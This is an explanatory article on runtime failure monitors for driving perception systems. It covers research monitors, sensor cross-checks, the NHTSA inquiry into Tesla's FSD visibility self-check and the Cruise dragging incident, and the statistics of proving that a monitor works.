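A detector produces too many activations for a small network to use directly, so designers summarise them. Each layer consists of channels, which are maps of where in the frame the network responds to a particular pattern. LFA averages each channel and learns how much weight to give each of four layers.

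TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, works on lidar data and uses five statistics per channel: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its best version combines them from two early parts of the detector over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The aim is to catch problems that build up gradually, such as a parked van hiding more and more of a cyclist.

The team tested TRIM on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes with two labelled frames per second. They looked for missed road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one road user, or placed it more than 3 metres from its true position, in 918 of 6,019 test frames.

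The table compares the AUROC of both monitors with that of signals based on the detector's own confidence.

| Monitor | Detector | Data | AUROC of monitor | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA | DETR | KITTI | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| LFA | Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| LFA | DETR | BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| LFA | Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| TRIM | CenterPoint | nuScenes | 0.704 | 0.436 |

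KITTI consists mostly of daytime driving in clear weather around one German city. On the more varied images in BDD100K, LFA was barely better than confidence. The two studies also used different confidence signals. Keser and Knoll trained a network to predict misses from the detector's scores, while Yatbaz and colleagues used the highest score in the frame. The highest score did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one gets a high score. The low figure of 0.436 is therefore not evidence that the detector's outputs are useless to a monitor.

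Using several frames raised TRIM's AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that catches half of the frames with a miss, TRIM also raises false alarms on 24% of the other frames. The false alarm rate rises to 50% when it catches 80% of the frames with a miss, and to 76% when it catches 95%. These false alarms are too frequent for a car to brake at every alarm, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as one source of evidence among several.

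TRIM's final network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so speed isn't a problem. Versions trained to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead had an AUROC of 0.687, slightly below the 0.692 of a comparable version for the current frame. Some of that ability to predict may come from misses that had already begun and continued.

Both monitors also evaluate the frame as a whole, so an alarm doesn't show where the missed object is. The car therefore can't determine whether to brake for someone ahead or leave more room on the right.

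The labels also cause problems. Keser and Knoll show false alarms on images where people had not labeled some distant vehicles, and suggest that LFA had identified a gap in perception. But the detector had found those vehicles, so an alarm about a missed object was still wrong.

### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

If a detector doesn't respond to a person in an unusual pose, its activations may look much like those for an empty street. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a foundation model that learned from images without labels.

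Their monitor converts each set of features into a direction in a 64-dimensional space. Training moves the two directions closer together for images in which the detector found everyone and farther apart for images in which it missed someone. In use, a wide angle between them triggers an alarm. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the designers expect meaningless features to trigger an alarm too.

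They tested the monitor on everyday photographs instead of driving scenes. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. They then set a threshold intended to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. Among the images the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people. The monitor only sets aside images that probably contain missed people. It doesn't find those people, and a car still has to drive through the scene.

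The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six collections, including sketches, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather, the most relevant case for driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from DINO. The rival methods that used only the detector's features were at a disadvantage because they had never trained on examples of misses. When the team replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier that used both sets of features, it scored 83.7%, almost as good. DINO also has to process every image, which adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues leave for future work.

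### Other sensors, time and maps

DINO processes the same image as the detector, so it can't help if low sun hides a pedestrian. Other checks can use information that isn't in the activations computed from the camera image.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of sensor | A pedestrian whom glare hides from the camera | A pedestrian whom a van hides from every sensor |
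| Consistency over time | A stopped car that vanishes from an open road | An object that the detector never found |
| A stored map | A traffic light or lane that the detector didn't report | Pedestrians, and changes since the mapping |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras as the best sensors for identifying objects, but sensitive to light and weather. Lidar measures shapes and distances accurately, but fog and rain scatter its pulses. Radar works in the dark and copes well with bad weather.

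*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how radar can reveal an obstacle that the camera software missed. The radar may give only the obstacle's position and speed, so the driving system has to allow for it being, for example, a car or a pedestrian. Even so, the radar reading shows where to brake, which an alarm from TRIM does not.

A second sensor can also show that a detected object isn't there. In a test for *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), camera software classified a poster as a truck, but lidar software didn't recognise any vehicle there. A monitor trained only to predict missed objects isn't designed to flag false detections like this.

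A car can sometimes do without recognizing objects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects, whether a person or a crate. On a road, such a rule can be too cautious, because many things that reflect a laser pulse are harmless.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that when sensors disagree, something is wrong, but it is often unclear which sensor is wrong. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the camera may have missed a car or the radar may have picked up a stray reflection. Comparing each sensor's results with its earlier ones can help identify which is wrong.

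Disagreement is also common when both sensors work normally. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, examined about 400,000 labelled objects in three collections. They found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera software, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually trust lidar more. Lidar had a greater advantage behind the car than in front. A monitor must therefore account for how often the two sensors normally disagree about each kind of object at each position relative to the car, or it will raise alarms about ordinary traffic cones.

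Some faults affect several sensors at once or disrupt the comparison between them. Fog weakens cameras and lidar. Vibration can shift one sensor relative to another, so that the same pedestrian appears in two places even though both sensors work. Possenti and colleagues add that software which combines sensors can hide a fault by giving less weight to bad data. The car still drives safely for the moment, but nobody learns that it has lost its backup.

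Checks over time compare what the system detects with how objects are expected to behave. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) calls this plausibility checking. These checks don't require knowing how the detector works. In the stopped-car example, such a check could raise an alarm after three misses, because a stationary car doesn't vanish from an open road. That would leave 1.1 seconds before the crash became unavoidable.

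*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) combines plausibility checks with direct comparisons between reported objects and sensor data. In a test on nuScenes recordings with artificial position errors, the sensor comparison caught about 90% of the larger errors. Most of the larger errors it missed involved objects that were partly or fully hidden from the lidar by other objects. The plausibility checks took about 5 milliseconds for 30 objects, which is fast enough for a system running at 10 frames per second.

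A map similarly lets a car predict which fixed objects it should detect. If the map shows a traffic light at the next junction and the camera software detects none, the software, the map or the car's estimate of its position is wrong. The car can also compare its planned path with the mapped edge of the road, which catches some bad decisions even when the car has detected every object correctly.

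### When one network plans the whole drive

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path. A monitor for such a model can try to predict driving failures without first checking for missed objects.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this on three models in a driving simulator. Each model has internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. The monitor gives every item in these representations a risk score ℓ and combines the scores as

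g = ln(average of exp(ℓ)).

Suppose nine items score 0 and a crossing cyclist scores 5. The plain average is only 0.5, but g is about 2.8, so g still reflects the cyclist's high score despite the nine harmless items.

The team trained the monitor to predict whether the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. They then set its threshold so that the monitor raised false alarms on at most 5% of frames.

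| Driving model | AUROC | Failures with a warning | Average warning time for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 71% | 1.7 s |

A car at 40 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 1.6 seconds to stop. These warnings could therefore help an automatic brake, but they leave a human almost no time to react before braking. The team chose the thresholds on the test routes themselves, which favours the monitor. With thresholds fixed beforehand, it caught between 50% and 72% of failures on new routes and raised false alarms on 3% to 6% of frames. The study didn't test whether braking after an alarm would have prevented the failures.

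Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the driving model's internal representations in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They used VAD on recorded drives and counted a failure when its planned path differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds. A monitor using VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. One using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features didn't improve it.

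That comparison favours the planned path, because the path helps to define the failure. A large difference from the human driver may also be harmless, for instance if VAD only planned to drive more slowly. Advani and colleagues therefore tried other definitions of failure. For plans that would pass within 1 metre of another road user, the two monitors were about equally mediocre, scoring 0.705 and 0.703. For plans that touched the edge of the road when the human driver's path didn't, the monitor without internal features was better, scoring 0.818 to the other's 0.780.

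The simulator study had found an advantage for internal representations, but the methods it compared them with apparently hadn't been trained on examples of failures. If the result from the recorded drives holds more widely, a separate company could build a monitor without access to the driving model's internals.

A monitor can score well without providing useful information. When Advani and colleagues defined a failure as a planned heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's, the navigation command alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.795. Wrong headings are common in turns but rare on straight roads, so a monitor can achieve a high score just by recognising a turn. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

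## What happened when cars misjudged their own state?

Researchers tested those monitors on recorded or simulated drives, where a missed failure could not hurt anyone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Teslas on public roads fail to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their cameras' view. In an earlier case, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco detected that it had hit something but misjudged where the impact was. It then dragged a pedestrian along the road during a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger.

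### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. In mid-2021 the company began switching its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and it sent out a software update with a new degradation detection system, designed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the switch by arguing that cameras had become so good that adding radar made the signal noisier. By removing radar, Tesla gave up an external check on the cameras and came to rely on an intrinsic one.

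NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in which cars had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). NHTSA initially examined whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the inquiry to the degradation detection system and counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik describes this stage as often the last before a recall. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

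NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) provides the main evidence. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

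The same glare can make FSD miss a vehicle and keep the self-check from raising an alarm, so it isn't surprising that both failures happened together. Suppose that in heavy glare FSD misses a vehicle ahead once in 100 encounters, and the self-check fails to raise an alarm once in ten. If the failures were independent, both would happen once in 1,000 encounters. If the self-check failed every time FSD missed the vehicle, both would happen once in 100.

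The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, although in March 2026 the agency didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

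Nine crashes can't show whether the self-check catches most dangerous conditions or very few. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The crash count also leaves out most of the self-check's successes, because when the system gives a good warning and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report.

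### From glare to handover

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One of them divides the self-check into steps that Tesla can time separately (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Glare, fog or dust first comes into view | The system recognises reduced visibility |
| Decision | The system recognises reduced visibility | It decides to keep driving or disengage |
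| Alert | The system detects reduced visibility | It alerts the driver |
| Handover | The system alerts the driver | It disengages |

These steps have to fit into very little time. Suppose a car at 90 km/h enters glare 150 metres before a stopped truck that FSD hasn't detected. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 45 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 105 metres, or 4.2 seconds. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), gives 2 to 3 seconds as a typical response time for an unexpected hazard at night. If the Tesla driver takes as long, the car has only 1.2 to 2.2 seconds to recognise the glare and alert the driver. A system that recognises the glare in half a second but takes another three to sound an alarm would warn the driver too late, even though it would do well in a test of recognition.

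A car can hand control back to the driver too quickly or too slowly. If the system disengages half a second after the alert, nobody is driving until the driver responds. If it stays engaged for ten seconds, software with a poor view of the road keeps driving unless the driver intervenes.

NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Whether that distance is long enough depends on the car's speed. Suppose fog cuts FSD's detection range to 80 metres, and the software takes half a second to start braking. At 90 km/h the car needs about 57 metres to stop, but at 120 km/h it needs about 96. A good self-check would have to account for the car's speed as well as the fog.

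Measuring recognition time requires evidence from outside the self-check. A system that recognises glare three seconds late has no record of when the glare began, so someone has to review the video or compare it with another sensor. The request also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can answer that only from tests and crash reviews in which people already knew that visibility was poor.

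### False alarms and quieter warnings

A system that raised an alarm whenever the sun was low would rarely miss dangerous glare, but drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarm. NHTSA therefore asks about changes since April 2023 intended to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections.

NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correct silences for two components, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. With those counts, NHTSA could calculate each component's sensitivity and precision. The agency also asks how many fog, glare and dust examples Tesla used to train and test the components. A high overall score could hide poor performance on dust if the test data contained hardly any dust examples.

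In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent message on a screen, so drivers might have taken longer to respond even if the software became faster at recognising glare. But drivers also learn to ignore a chime that often sounds for no good reason, as hospital staff can with repeated sepsis alerts. Without the rates of false alarms and missed messages, we can't tell whether the change made drivers safer.

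In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. A footnote on Tesla's website adds that FSD doesn't make the car autonomous. An attentive driver can see fog through the windscreen without an alert.

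But drivers can't tell how badly fog affects the cameras just by seeing it. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has also asked Tesla to explain public statements that could give drivers the wrong impression. For example, when someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

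Supervision also fails if the driver stops paying attention. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car in California, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he or she had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part, so this crash isn't evidence about the self-check.

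Tesla also says it has reduced the underlying problem. In an April 2025 earnings call, it described direct photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. If Tesla is right, FSD would need fewer glare warnings. The technique wouldn't necessarily help with fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

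A change to the camera images could also affect the self-check. Suppose a monitor learned to recognise glare by its large white patches, and new processing turns those patches grey. The monitor might then raise no alarm even when the processing had failed to reveal a vehicle hidden by the glare. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its alarm thresholds because of photon counting.

NHTSA has raised concerns but hasn't found a defect. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's requests, including the one for details of individual crashes. Tesla's answers about the timing of the self-check were still due on 12 August. Apparently, the investigation was still open in early December and had not led to a recall.

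### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the taxi, which had no passengers. It hit her, ran over her and stopped, then almost immediately started moving again, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
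|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, with the taxi still 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels puts it into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise later wrote that the taxi "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. That was the moment she landed, so the taxi would have had to react instantly or anticipate the danger. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

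The dragging was a separate failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software made the car either pull over out of traffic or stay put, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

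Exponent traced the mistake to the software's estimate of where the pedestrian was just before impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that she was so close that the taxi's body largely hid her from its lidar. The taxi's map also mislabelled the edge of its lane. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover would normally end, but because of the map error the software judged that it still had to move. If either the map or the judgement about the collision had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

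The software had also recognised the pedestrian only intermittently in the two seconds before impact, but Exponent found that this didn't contribute to the dragging. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A monitor that checked only whether the taxi had recognised a person would therefore have missed the important error about her position.

The taxi had a system that monitored its own condition and ranked malfunctions in five degraded states, from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. Just before the crash, the taxi was in none of these states. Koopman notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a system that checked for malfunctions had none to detect.

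That system eventually stopped the taxi, though without identifying the problem. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. When the difference grew large enough, the taxi entered a degraded state and slowed to a halt. This was a redundancy check, like comparing a speed sensor with an acceleration sensor, and it required no information about what was under the car. Koopman writes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

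Cruise commissioned Exponent's analysis and redacted much of the public version, so outsiders can't check every step. The central finding is still credible because Cruise acknowledged the same error when it recalled all 950 copies of its driverless software. Cruise had been less open at first, and three weeks after the crash California suspended its driverless permit and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

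### A missed warning or a harmful response

The two cases call for different remedies. If NHTSA's concerns are right, Tesla's self-check needs to detect poor visibility more often and warn drivers sooner. Cruise's taxi needed a better test of whether it was safe to move. A more sensitive alarm wouldn't have helped, because the taxi had already detected the collision.

More sensitive alarms could add to the danger in a driverless car, because each alarm may trigger a manoeuvre. A car that detects severe glare and starts to pull over must still find its way to the side of the road through that glare. If it needs the same cameras to do so, it is relying on information that the alarm has just indicated might be unreliable. Stopping in the lane requires less information, but another vehicle may hit the stopped car, which is the danger that a fallback like Cruise's pullover is meant to avoid.

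The goal of such a manoeuvre is usually called a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. The danger of reaching that stop depends on the situation, which the taxi had misjudged.

The taxi had enough evidence to make a more cautious decision. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before losing track of her, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout the dragging. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already pulling over.

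Cruise updated its software and said the new version would have kept the taxi stationary in this collision. It also estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a collision this early was unlikely if the lower rate was correct.

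The update corrected a known error, but the software could still misjudge a different kind of collision. Requiring an operator's approval before the car moves again would also protect against some of those mistakes, provided the operator could see the problem. The car would stand in traffic for longer, but only after a collision. In San Francisco, waiting ten seconds would have given the operators time to see that a person was under the car.

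## How can anyone know that the self-check works?

An operator who has to approve each restart checks the car's judgement from outside, but many monitors have no such check. A learned monitor is itself a model with its own training data, so a distribution shift can make it fail at the same time as the model it monitors. Suppose developers choose an alarm threshold that flags 5% of the cases the model gets right. After a change of scanner, the same threshold might flag 1% or 40% of them. Without labels, a hospital sees only the total number of alarms, which can rise because either the model or the monitor has got worse.

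### What counts as success?

A monitor can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and these mistakes have different consequences. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to compare monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost when the monitor rejects good outputs. A monitor that rejects every output leaves no residual hazard, but the aircraft can never use the software.

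An alarm also has to come in time, which sensitivity counted by frame doesn't measure. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second misses a stopped car for 50 frames, and the monitor raises an alarm in the last 35. The monitor's sensitivity is 70%, but its first alarm comes 1.5 seconds after the first miss. That is too late in the worst case described earlier, where the crash is unavoidable after 1.4 seconds. An average warning time can also hide late warnings. If half come 3 seconds early and half come 0.2 seconds early, the average is 1.6 seconds.

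In driving, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was right, even afterwards. If a monitor makes a car brake and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or been pointless. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that finding out requires using data from before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The result depends on assumptions about how other road users would have moved.

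They also show how a log with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. One of their examples is a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If only ten of those decisions called for braking, the monitor missed a fifth of them, even though almost all 50,000 decisions were correct. If the log recorded four failures without separating misses from false alarms, the share missed could be anything from 0% to 40%.

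### When errors are rare

Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct cases.

| Per 100,000 cases | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the monitor's alarms flag real errors. For half of them to do so, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one correct case in 1,100. This problem isn't visible in the AUROC, which would be 0.98 at the monitor's current detection and false-alarm rates if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

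*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) illustrates the gap between sensitivity and precision. Its classifiers predicted which encounters in simulated drives would end in failure. In all but one scenario, they caught between 64% and 86% of the failures, but only 12% to 41% of their alarms were correct. The tests deliberately searched for failures, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary roads.

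A car processes far more cases than a hospital. At 10 frames per second, a monitor evaluates 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Designers therefore have to combine alarms over time, for instance by acting only on three in a row. If false alarms were independent, this rule would cut them to about 4.5 an hour (36,000 × 0.05³). Waiting for the third alarm would also delay the response by at least 0.2 seconds.

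But false alarms are rarely independent. If low sun causes one, it will probably cause another in the next frame. If the 1,800 false alarms came in 36 runs of 50 frames, the rule would remove none of them, and the car would still respond to 36 false alarms an hour.

### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures. If the monitor missed exactly 1%, the chance of it catching n failures without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So if the monitor catches about 300 failures without a miss, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 labelled cases.

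A single miss raises the requirement from 299 failures to 473. Even a monitor that misses 0.5% of failures, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299.

At 10 frames per second, a car records 300,000 frames in a little over eight hours, but that is too little driving because the calculation requires independent failures. If the system misses the same pedestrian in 50 consecutive frames, that is closer to one failure than to 50. If each failure lasted five seconds and one frame in 1,000 were still bad, collecting 300 separate failures would take about 417 hours of labelled driving. The result would apply only to the mix of roads and weather in those hours, and a software update could invalidate it.

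The numbers are much larger for whole vehicles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident before anyone could say with 95% confidence that they have fatal accidents no more often than human drivers.

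Evidence from before the road tests can change that figure. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles of road testing, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The researchers suggest that strong initial confidence could come from verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Engineers can verify a rule that compares braking distance with the distance to an obstacle, but they can't yet do the same for a learned monitor, so testing has to supply more of the evidence.

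Published tests are often much smaller. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a neural network failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and a monitor that tracked objects over time caught 29 of the failures. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share the monitor misses runs from about 1% to 21%. The car would have had no warning of a missed failure, even though the paper describes such a miss as "a specification gap, not a monitor failure".

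### Repeating published results

Even a result based on thousands of cases may not carry over to another model. In a 2024 replication study, Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker, the monitor that compares a network's layers, on the only model its developers had released. SelfChecker caught 64% of the model's 1,955 errors and flagged 3% of its correct answers, close to the original results. About 84% of its alarms were right, but the model was wrong on a fifth of its images. If a model were wrong once in 1,000 cases and those two rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the alarms would be right.

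The second monitor, DeepInfer, analyses a network's weights to work out what conditions its inputs should meet. The team could reproduce its results for models of diabetes and house prices, but not for models of bank customers and credit risk. The two monitors' developers had defined "true positive" differently, so the published figures weren't comparable. Neither monitor ran on the other's type of data until the team changed the code.

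Some monitors then failed completely. DeepInfer raised no alarms for three of the 29 models that used tables of data, and SelfChecker flagged every case for another model. Plain accuracy can hide such a failure. One of the three models for which DeepInfer raised no alarms was right 81% of the time, so DeepInfer was also right 81% of the time. The team preferred the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for a monitor no better than chance.

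The study concludes that DeepInfer did best on average, but its tables are inconsistent. The errors a monitor catches and misses should add up to the model's total errors. The image model made 1,955 errors, but the table lists 3,938 caught and 463 missed. The 463 misses and the 1,492 cases listed as false alarms add up to 1,955, so the study probably swapped catches and false alarms. If so, DeepInfer caught 76% of the errors but also flagged 49% of the correct answers, and its coefficient was about 0.22 instead of the reported 0.63. DeepInfer's results for the other models have the same mismatch. With the same correction, it would have flagged 75% of one bank model's wrong answers and 70% of its right ones, so its flags would hardly help to identify errors.

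### Good scores across hospitals

Pooling results from several hospitals can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a program outlines an organ badly in 10% of scans at one hospital and 90% at another, and each hospital supplies 100 scans. A monitor that detected only which hospital a scan came from would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the combined scans. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

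Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, found that this affects real comparisons. They tested monitors on prostate outlines from five sites, where the average overlap with an expert's outline ranged from 18% to 89%. They scored each monitor by the gap between its risk-coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking, so a lower score is better.

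| Monitor | All sites together | Average within sites |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Image features around the outline | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Features of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The shape monitor looks far better than the one using features around the outline on the pooled scans, but the two are statistically indistinguishable within sites. A hospital choosing a monitor for its own scans needs the within-site figures in the second column, while a central team that checks scans from many hospitals also benefits from knowing which sites are difficult. The sites had only 12 to 30 scans each, so the within-site figures are imprecise.

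*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score did best in all settings. A hospital therefore can't assume that a monitor that ranks highly on a benchmark will work locally.

### Do artificial faults predict real ones?

Collecting hundreds of real failures is slow, so developers often create their own by damaging images or sensor data. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked how well such tests predict the effect of a new scanner. They trained classifiers to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. They also tried simple alterations, such as adding contrast or blur. The change in performance under the best of these alterations had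 a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change between scanners.

A generative model did much better by redrawing each X-ray as if the new scanner had taken it. Results on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change. For mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the method underestimated some of the declines. The model had learned from images taken by the new scanner, though it didn't need their diagnoses, so a developer can't use it to prepare for a scanner from which nobody has collected images.

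In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared tests on recordings with tests on a real car for two driving systems, one using a camera and the other lidar. They prepared 72 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data. In the tests on the car, a Volkswagen on a public street, they used only those that ran fast enough to alter live sensor data.

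For the camera system, steering errors on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. The recordings were especially poor at identifying the worst cases. None of the five conditions with the largest camera errors was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road.

With two lidar faults, the average detection rate did not predict whether the car would complete its route. Impulse noise left about 96% of the usual detections in place, but the car failed at all three strengths. Randomly removing lidar points reduced detections by about a quarter, yet the car still completed the route. During the drives, parked vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few frames, which may have disrupted route planning even when the average detection rate was high.

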